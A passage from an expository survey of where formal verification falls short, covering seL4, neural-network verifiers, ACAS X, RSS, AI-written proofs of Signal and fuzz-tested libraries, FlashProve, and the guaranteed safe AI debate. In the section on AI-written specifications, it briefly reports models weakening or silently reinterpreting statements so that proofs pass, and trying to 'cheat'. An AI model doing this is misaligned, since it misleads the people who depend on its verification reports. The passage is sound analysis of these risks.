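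The developers had stated this omission themselves, and they initially considered a proof about timing infeasible. Attacks on other systems made the problem more urgent. Researchers had extracted encryption keys from programs running on a different core of the same processor, and the Spectre attacks used timing to leak secrets from otherwise harmless code.

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argued that an operating system should prevent timing leaks as systematically as it protects memory, and they built a version of seL4 to do so. Whenever the processor switches between groups of programs that must stay isolated, the kernel clears the caches inside the core. Clearing takes longer if the previous group changed more data, so its duration could also leak information. The kernel therefore always waits until the longest possible clearing time has passed.

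Clearing the large cache that several cores share would be too slow, so the kernel divides it among the groups. Each page of memory can occupy only a certain part of this cache, called its colour. A cache of size *S* has *S*/(*wP*) colours, where *P* is the page size and *w* is the number of places where the cache can hold a given item. An 8 MB cache with 4 KB pages and *w* = 16 has 128 colours that the kernel can divide among the groups. Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code would leave traces in the cache.

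Ordinary x86 and Arm processors turned out to have internal state that no instruction could fully clear. Hardware researchers therefore gave an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction that clears such state. This increased the chip's area by 0.4% and closed all of the processor's known timing channels that rely on such state.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) worked on a proof for this design in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. They couldn't model the exact sequence of memory accesses because manufacturers deliberately leave unspecified how processors reorder instructions. Instead, they used an over-approximation, the set of all addresses a group of programs might access. If this set stays inside the group's own part of memory, the order of the accesses doesn't matter.

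Buckley and colleagues' theorem establishes time protection for any system that keeps track of these addresses and runs on hardware that meets a list of requirements. When they published it, they had not yet connected it to seL4's existing proofs, which run to well over a million lines. The work also assumes a single core and excludes leaks through heat, power use and the memory controller. Even so, it replaces an omission with explicit requirements that chip designers can check.

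### Neural networks and rounded numbers

Most tools for verifying neural networks prove properties of a function on real numbers, but computers run the networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near one million are spaced 0.0625 apart. Adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 therefore gives 1,000,000, and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 0.01. A network adds many numbers, in an order that depends on the software and the processor.

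Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether small floating-point errors could make a proof wrong. They used MIPVerify, a tool meant either to prove that no change to an image up to a certain size alters its label, or to find such a change. For each of two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour pictures, they took 32 images that the tool had certified. They darkened each image until the tool only just certified it, then looked for a change within the size limit that altered the label in practice.

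Jia and Rinard did this for five ways of running the networks in the PyTorch library, a total of 320 cases. They succeeded in 82, of which 66 involved colour pictures. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used one faster but less accurate method of calculation. They deliberately worked at the edge of what the tool would certify, so these rates do not apply to ordinary images.

Jia and Rinard reject the simple remedy of leaving a margin, such as proving robustness to changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999. They argue that the margin is not guaranteed to be large enough, and that whoever supplies the network may be able to enlarge the errors. Tools that over-approximate have some margin built in, and one of them, CROWN, certified none of the darkened digits. But Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which CROWN also gave a wrong certificate.

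Some tools round all their bounds outwards, so the bounds are certain to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that the deployed network may still produce a value outside those bounds. To demonstrate this, they built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the calculation. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% in one software library when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

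Szász and colleagues then tested eight verification tools, in ten configurations, on their networks. All ten configurations detected the hidden behaviour in the network sensitive to the number of images, but none detected it in the network sensitive to precision or in a third network, where it depended on a rarer order of addition. The third network behaved normally in all eight environments where the researchers ran it, so its danger remained theoretical. The failure to detect the precision-sensitive behaviour is more serious because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both in everyday use.

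A proof about the verification tool itself doesn't solve the problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. It approves an image if

*m* > *L*ε,

where *m* is the lead of the winning label over each rival, ε is the size of the permitted change and *L* limits how fast the lead can shrink. If *m* is 2, *L* is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label is safe in exact arithmetic.

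For three ordinary networks, Murray found wrong certificates only when ε was about two millionths or less, which is far below the usual values and too small to matter. Murray then altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors, with little change in their accuracy. Of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits, at least 24 were now wrong, as were at least 7.9% of those for small colour pictures. The certifier couldn't detect the alteration because the altered networks were almost the same as the originals in exact arithmetic.

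Murray calculates a bound on the rounding error and requires the lead to cover that as well. The new method rejects every certificate that the search had refuted, and it lowers certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified. The theory also covers only certain types of network and a standard form of rounding.

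*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes another option: verifying the program, usually written in C, that runs the network. The model then includes the order of the calculations. Common file formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, don't record enough detail to determine that order.

### Aircraft advice outside the proved region

ACAS X, a system for airliners, warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb, descend or avoid doing either. The US Federal Aviation Administration led its development. Its designers define a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The advice comes from a large table of scores, which a computer optimised to make near collisions improbable without disturbing pilots too often.

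The table was too large for a direct proof. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. They used a theorem prover to prove that these regions were safe in their model, then checked whether the table gave each piece of advice only inside its safe region.

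The check covered all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the table gives advice outside the safe region at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, even though other advice would be provably safe there. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no available advice is provably safe.

In one of these counterexamples, two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and approach each other at 180 ft/s. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 50 ft/s, while the other is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 50 ft/s. If both keep these speeds, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 ft apart. When they pass each other after 22 seconds, the climbing aircraft is about 1,000 ft above the other.

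However, the table's advice was "do not climb". A pilott who obeys at once still climbs another 155 ft while levelling off. The other aircraft descends 1,111 ft in the 22 seconds, so it passes only 66 ft below. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving that estimate. The ACAS X team had independently found the same type of fault through simulations, according to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), a later paper by Jeannin and colleagues.

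Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms because, in the model, the pilot follows the first piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. In the later paper, the researchers therefore also accepted advice if later advice could still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. The designers used counterexamples from both checks as demanding test cases for the full system.

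In other respects the model was too restrictive. It assumed that both aircraft's positions and speeds were known perfectly and that the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. An intruder that turns or starts to climb could cause a near collision from a state inside the region proved safe. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses such maneuvers by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot also makes decisions, perhaps out of confusion.

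The comparison also covered only the points listed in the table. ACAS X interpolates the scores between those points, which can produce advice that none of the neighbouring points would give. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

### Braking assumptions between two cars

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the required gap is the distance the rear car covers while responding and braking, minus the front car's braking distance, or zero if the result is negative.

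In the earlier example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.3 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 6.1 m while accelerating to 20.6 m/s and another 53.0 m while braking. The front car stops in 25.0 m, so the gap must be at least 6.1 + 53.0 − 25.0 = 34.1 m.

As Koopman and colleagues found, the required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. Even modest changes make a large difference to the two cars in this example:

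| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 39 m |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 52 m |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 62 m |

If the rear car keeps 34 m but worn tyres reduce its braking to 3 m/s², it hits the front car at about 10 m/s (37 km/h). The last row represents a slippery road on which both cars lose half their grip. Both braking distances double, so the difference between them doubles too. A rear car that still kept 34 m would hit the front car at nearly 11 m/s.

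The formula can also fail when the rear car has the better brakes, and Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case. With braking rates of 8 m/s² for the rear car and 4 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives a negative result, so the required gap is zero. But the rear car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, and in the worst case it needs a gap of about 0.7 m to avoid touching the front car.

Koopman and colleagues found these problems by calculation rather than from a crash. The extra term repairs the formula, but engineers still have to choose the braking rates. A car can measure its own braking, but it can't easily find out how good the brakes and tyres of the car in front are, so the front car's braking rate remains an assumption.

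### How the omissions came to light

The five models went wrong in different ways, most of which fit the earlier classification of specification errors.

| Case | What the model lacked | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | An event: installing a key again | An attack by researchers |
| seL4 | A variable: the state of the caches | The developers' own statement of scope |
| Neural networks | The rounding in each calculation | Searches for wrong certificates |
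| ACAS X | Table advice outside the proved regions | Comparison with the proof, and simulation |
| RSS | Weaker or unequal brakes | Recalculation with other values |

The omission in the WPA2 model went unnoticed for 12 years. It was probably the hardest of the five to notice, because nothing in the model referred to installing the key a second time. In RSS, the braking rates appear in the formula, so anyone can try other values. One case of each kind is too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that reviewers should spend more time on what a model omits than on the numbers it contains.

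None of these gaps made a proof checker reject a proof, but in two cases formal methods helped to find the failures. Jia and Rinard used the verifier to find the images where rounding was most likely to matter. With the safe regions for ACAS X, a computer could check billions of situations without simulating how each would unfold. For WPA2, a second proof came only after the attacks, but it provided evidence that the repair worked, which informal arguments had twice failed to provide.

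### The bias in published cases

Researchers usually write about a model's omissions because they have found or suspect a failure, and they have less reason to publish when a model fits its system well. The published cases, like the audits, therefore can't be used to estimate how often verified systems fail. Murray's search at ordinary values of ε is a rare published example of an omission that was harmless in practice.

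The percentages in these studies don't measure how often the systems fail in normal use. The 2.3% for ACAS X is a share of the points in a table, and the designers placed those points more densely where encounters may be more dangerous. That figure also includes advice that the system would have corrected a few seconds later. The networks built by Szász and colleagues show what a malicious supplier could do, not what an ordinary one is likely to deliver.

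Published cases also leave out omissions that nobody has found. Many skilled researchers examine WPA2 and seL4, but a verified factory controller may get no such scrutiny. A fairer estimate would require choosing a sample of verified systems before anyone knew how they had performed, then testing each equally thoroughly under conditions its model excludes.

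## Proofs written by AI and the specifications they rest on

Until recently there were few verified systems, because experts had to write the proofs by hand. In 2026 language models took over much of this work. A proof checker applies the same rules to a model's proof as to a person's, so it normally rejects a false step even if the author is unreliable. But models now write specifications too, and a proof checker can't check whether those are correct.

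### What a proof costs now

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* estimates that verifying cryptographic code from scratch with AI costs a few dollars per line on average, though the cost varies widely with the algorithm and the model. At $3 a line, verifying a 10,000-line library would cost $30,000.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports an even cheaper case. Its system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. But CryptoProver started with contracts for the library and a set of trusted components, and the fees don't cover preparing them. It also verified the portable version of a ChaCha20 cipher implementation against the public standard, but the proof doesn't cover the versions that use vector instructions.

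Projects also report large savings in people's time. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reports that a proof about part of the compiler for the Move programming language took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, formalising a cryptography paper took one to two times as much human time as writing it, where ten times is common. People spent most of that time on statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. Both comparisons rely on estimates, since no second team did the same work without AI.

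### Fuzz tests as specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that avoided much of the work of writing specifications. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests such libraries by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash.

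Developers had already written a short test program for each part of a library they wanted to fuzz. The test program takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The implicit specification is that the program should exit normally for every input, but a fuzzer can try only some of them. Trying all 2⁶⁴ eight-byte inputs at 100,000 a second would take almost six million years.

Claude turned fuzz tests into formal specifications and proved them for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems establish that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

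This method partly answers De Millo and colleagues' objection that people tend to adjust a program and its specification to fit each other, because the developers had written the tests earlier and for another purpose. Claude still had to translate the tests, so somebody has to check the translation.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the attempt to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. Claude repaired bugs and then proved the repaired versions safe.

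The property is easy to state but weak. A decompression library that returned the wrong file would satisfy it, as would one that did nothing and exited. The theorems also don't cover functions that no fuzz test calls. They apply only to single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs running on a model of Linux.

Reports of the proofs' total length differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives 180 million lines, which implies about 750,000 per entry point, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. Nobody is going to read proofs of either length, so people have to rely on Rocq to check them and on their own judgement to assess the specifications.

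### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind tried to verify more demanding properties of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced that AI agents using a system called AlphaProof Code had verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and language models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs, and other agents audited the result and picked out about 1% of the code for people to look at again. The verification took four weeks.

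Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million on the compiled program. The summary line of DeepMind's announcement gives a lower figure, over three million. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the total at about 6.5 million and adds that the proof rests on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers must trust. Those lines are only one in 250, but reading them at 100 lines an hour would take more than six working weeks.

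The theorems concern two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys, so that someone who steals a key can't work out the earlier ones and loses access after a fresh exchange. This recovery works only if the thief no longer has access to the device. Libnanews also points out that PQXDH protects secrecy against quantum computers, but its mutual authentication still depends on an assumption about classical cryptography.

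The proof represents the low-level cryptographic operations by contracts and doesn't include their code. An error in one of these operations, like libcrux's byte-order bug, would make an assumption of the theorem false without affecting the proof.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, built from Signal's library libsignal, and leaves out the rest of the library. The phone apps contain other builds of libsignal and a great deal of other code, so ETV Bharat overstates the result when it describes it as reaching "the exact code running on devices". The theorem would remain true even if somebody added code to the app that copied messages before encryption.

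To test their specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. The specifications therefore aren't vacuous, since they exclude at least two mistakes that programmers have made. The test is weaker evidence about mistakes nobody has made yet, because both bugs were already known. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined and that Google would not disclose the cost.

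### Trusting the machine instead of the compiler

Both projects proved theorems about compiled code, the instructions a processor carries out. A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translates the source code correctly, and compilers have many bugs.

Even a correct compiler can remove a check that a programmer wrote for safety. A C programmer may guard against numbers that are too large by checking whether *x* + 100 is less than *x*, expecting the sum to wrap round to a negative number. The C standard doesn't define the result of such an overflow, so the compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the check. A proof about the source code that assumed wrapping would then rely on a check that is missing from the compiled program.

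Another advantage Keles mentions is that one processor model works for all programming languages, while verifying source code requires a separate model of each.

In exchange, readers have to trust the models of the processor and the operating system. In the Signal project, agents wrote the first version of these models, including the definitions of memory, system calls and Linux processes, so AI helped write the trusted base as well as the proof. Even official descriptions can be wrong, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich found with RISC-V. Their xv6 proof covered the operating-system kernel, whereas the new proofs assume that Linux behaves as modelled. If every request for memory succeeded in a model of Linux, a proof based on that model wouldn't cover crashes caused by running out of memory.

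A theorem about compiled code also applies only to one file. A new release or a different compiler setting produces different instructions and needs a new proof, which is practical now that AI can write it. The choice of processor is a bigger limitation for the 123 libraries. Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors, so they don't run the RISC-V programs that Claude verified. Extending the result to those devices means assuming that the compiler treated the source code equivalently for each processor, which puts the compiler back into the trusted base.

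Proofs about source code can leave even more unverified. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, and the proof about zlib didn't cover it.

### FlashProve and its three versions

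Customers who pay to use a language model over the internet can't tell which model answered them. In November 2026, Anthropic and partners in academia and industry released FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a cryptographic proof to a reply. The provider first publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model. The customer's software then checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the model's parameters.

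Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system has three versions: a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete (it accepts honest proofs), sound (it rejects false claims) and zero-knowledge (it reveals nothing about the parameters). But the developers do not promise that the three versions agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the release includes a visualisation tool to help.

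Two programs can check a reply's proof. One is written in Lean, and a theorem guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness result. It is slow, so customers would normally use a faster C++ program, to which the theorem doesn't automatically apply. The two programs agreed on every test proof, which is useful evidence, but an attacker would look for a proof on which they disagree.

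The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. This doesn't affect soundness, because a sound protocol rejects false claims however the provider produced them. But a faulty generator could leak information about the parameters, so the trusted base for secrecy has to include the generator.

The model in the proof also differs from the models that companies serve. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers normally use floating-point numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies the researchers had generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice of word fragment at every position. An honest provider that answered in the ordinary way could therefore fail the strict check. A looser check tolerates such differences but gives less assurance about which model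 produced the reply. Generating the proofs also takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as reading the prompt normally does.

### How good AI-written specifications are

On small problems, language models write specifications well. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of programming exercises in Lean. Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems. For 81.3%, they also passed the benchmark's check, which requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to a reference specification. A reasonable specification can fail this check if, for example, the exercise doesn't mention empty lists and the specification treats them differently from the reference.

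Real systems are harder to specify. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) summarises results from SysMoBench, in which language models describe existing distributed systems in TLA+. Their descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe etcd's version of Raft, a well-known method for keeping servers in agreement, it produced essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

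Newer models may do better. Claude Fable 5 got a perfect score on Dubray's payment code, though that program was probably much easier to describe than etcd.

A model can also make a false statement provable by changing the statement's meaning. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45, but the researchers asked a tool to formalise the false claim that it is 51. The tool declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and the claim about 51 holds vacuously. All the specially trained tools in the study made silent changes of this kind, and those that were best at formalising true statements made them most often.

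In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Its statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. A third study looked at AI-written specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Some left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

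These figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't be combined into one error rate. But in each case a large share of the errors passed the automatic checks that people usually apply first. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken a statement instead of reporting a bug. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* also notes that models still try to "cheat".

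### Checking specifications at scale

The simplest check is to test the specification on examples. Suppose a sorting specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 2, it correctly accepts 1, 2, 3, but it also accepts an empty list. So examples of wrong outputs are as important as examples of right ones.

Mutation, which means breaking the verified program on purpose, can also find the same weakness. A sorting program that throws away its input would satisfy the weak specification, so the specification must be missing something. Fonseca and colleagues made such a change to IronFleet by hand, and the Signal team did the same with the two old bugs. A computer can produce thousands of these changes, but someone has to examine the ones that still pass verification, because some don't alter anything that matters.

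If the specification is a model of existing code, engineers can run both on the same generated inputs and compare the results, a technique called differential fuzzing. One AI-written model of ZooKeeper stored the servers' votes in a set and kept old votes, while the real program replaces a server's old vote with its new one. Only tests in which a server changes its vote would reveal the difference. If a server votes for A and then B, the model holds both votes, while the program holds only the vote for B.

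Such tests are easy when a computer can execute the specification. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the developers of the company's cryptographic library turn public standards into executable Lean specifications. Running libcrux's specification of ML-KEM once would have exposed the wrong constant in it.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer to avoid the problem by having an ordinary program translate the code into a formal model according to fixed rules. Engineers can prove such a translator correct, or at least fix a faulty rule once for all future translations, and they can do neither with a language model. However, fixed rules only help to describe what the code does, and can't supply a requirement that the programmers never thought of.

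The best available check on requirements is to restate them independently. Two people or models each write a specification from the same informal description, and a prover tries to show that the two are equivalent. CLEVER's check works this way. A failed attempt often points to an ambiguity in the description. Success is less informative if the same language model wrote both versions, since it may have misread the description the same way both times.

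### Where the bottleneck lies

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He expected the hard part to become defining the specification correctly, but regarded this as progress because writing a specification takes much less work than writing a proof by hand. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), Max von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty agreed that verification is a natural use for AI, but argued that formal code can be sloppy too, even when a proof checker accepts it.

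DeepMind's experience supports Kleppmann's prediction. Its researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. Tolmach and Klaus also think the bottleneck is specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their example is convincing. Before proving anything about a queue that several programs share, engineers have to decide whether its order matters, whether memory can run out and which operations happen in a single step.

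Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to measuring how much a stated requirement helps in finding bugs. A logic bug violates a rule that the program should obey, often one that nobody has written down. The researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on old versions of four programs that together contained 21 known bugs. In some trials, they also gave it the rule that the bug violated. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports how many bugs each method found.

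| Method | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Writing an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed, 13 suspected |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The informal proofs led to all 21 bugs with the rule but only 8 without it, so the model's main difficulty was working out what the program should do. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of a specification, because each rule also hinted at where to look. A designer who writes rules before anyone knows of a bug can't give such a hint.

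Models are also getting better at inferring the rules. When they reviewed code without being given any rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement comes from memory, since newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. But on the nine bugs that no model recalled, the number found rose from zero to one to five. If this trend continues, AI may remove part of the specification bottleneck too, at least for rules that a careful reader could infer from the code.

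An imperfect specification does less harm when the aim is to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Developers can confirm each bug in the real program even if the formal model that led to it was inaccurate, but they can't check a claim that no bugs remain in the same way. Keles likewise says he trusts a bug report more readily than an announcement that somebody has verified a system.

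The length of a specification depends on the subject. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that such proofs can be cross-checked with several independently written versions of Lean's checker. The statement of the hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have known it since the nineteenth century. By contrast, Succinct's developers found that checking the statements for a full cryptographic protocol can require reading a thousand lines of Lean, and the Signal proof depends on 26,000 lines.

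Cryptography has public standards, but for most software nobody has written down what it should do. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. Keles doubts that anyone can completely specify some parts of a program, such as the user interface, where correctness depends on taste and habit.

Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties they have proved and what they trust without proof. The looser term used to do little harm, because researchers rarely spent years proving a trivial property and other experts reviewed the results. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of formally verified software a thousandfold, but the number of people able to review its specifications has not grown nearly as fast.

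## The dispute over formal guarantees for advanced AI

Language models can now prove properties of ordinary programs for a few dollars a line. A more ambitious idea is to use proofs to stop powerful AI systems from doing harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Wing.

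Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in advanced AI systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

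### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. In the usual design, the AI can't act directly. It submits each plan or program with a proof, and a simple "gatekeeper" lets it through only if the proof is valid.

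In the formal definition, a world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A policy π is a rule for choosing the AI's actions. The specification ψ assigns each pair of π and *m* a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes a range for this number, and the system qualifies if the range is acceptable, for example 0.999 to 1.

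The model returns a set of distributions because its builders may not know the right probabilities. For instance, it might allow any probability between 0.2 and 0.6 that a driver charges an electric car tonight. The guarantee must hold for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour this way, since nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a person.

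They also grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a selection of their levels.

| World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none, with assumptions implicit in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a black-box simulator trained on data | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures |
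| 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties | 8: a search with a known bound on what it has missed |
| 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a proven bound on the probability of failure |
| 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

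Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level for another, so a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator guarantees only how the simulator behaves.

### What the world model has to contain

The definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and to over-approximate them if feasible. As in the braking proof, the model must include everything that can actually happen. The gatekeeper must also permit only actions that are truly safe.

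Suppose an AI manages a million home chargers for electric cars, each drawing 7 kW. It can start chargers and set the price of electricity. Under the specification, total demand must never rise by more than 1 GW within a minute. In the world model, at most 50,000 drivers plug in during any one minute, which adds 0.35 GW. The verifier therefore allows the AI to start another 90,000 chargers in that minute, bringing the total increase to 0.98 GW.

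Now the AI cuts the price from midnight, and 200,000 drivers plug in within a minute, raising demand by 1.4 GW. The proof was valid, but the model left out the drivers' response to the price, so the real grid reached a state outside the model's reachable set.

The second containment can fail too. If the AI starts 100 chargers in one street, they draw 700 kW, which may overload a local transformer built for 500 kW. National demand hardly changes, so the specification permits an unsafe action.

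A capable AI makes both errors more dangerous. An AI that looks for the cheapest or fastest plan may find one that is attractive because the model omits its harm, whereas a car's brakes don't search for weaknesses in the model of the car. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as a reason specifications for strong planners may need to be highly accurate.

### Can a conservative model be useful?

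Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof about a world model is at best a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world. Philosophers and computer scientists had the same argument about ordinary programs in the 1970s and 1980s, but a world model for advanced AI has to cover far more. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers verified its software before it landed on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

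In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, with a gap between each and the next. For the chargers, the property is that the lights stay on, the specification is the 1 GW limit, the implementation is the control program, and reality is the grid. A proof can close the gap between specification and implementation. In his view, adding a world model has only moved the gap "around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed specific threats and worked out whether each is a problem.

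Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but says a sound over-approximation is enough. Such a model doesn't need the complete data about starting conditions that Dickson considers unobtainable for most AI threats. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

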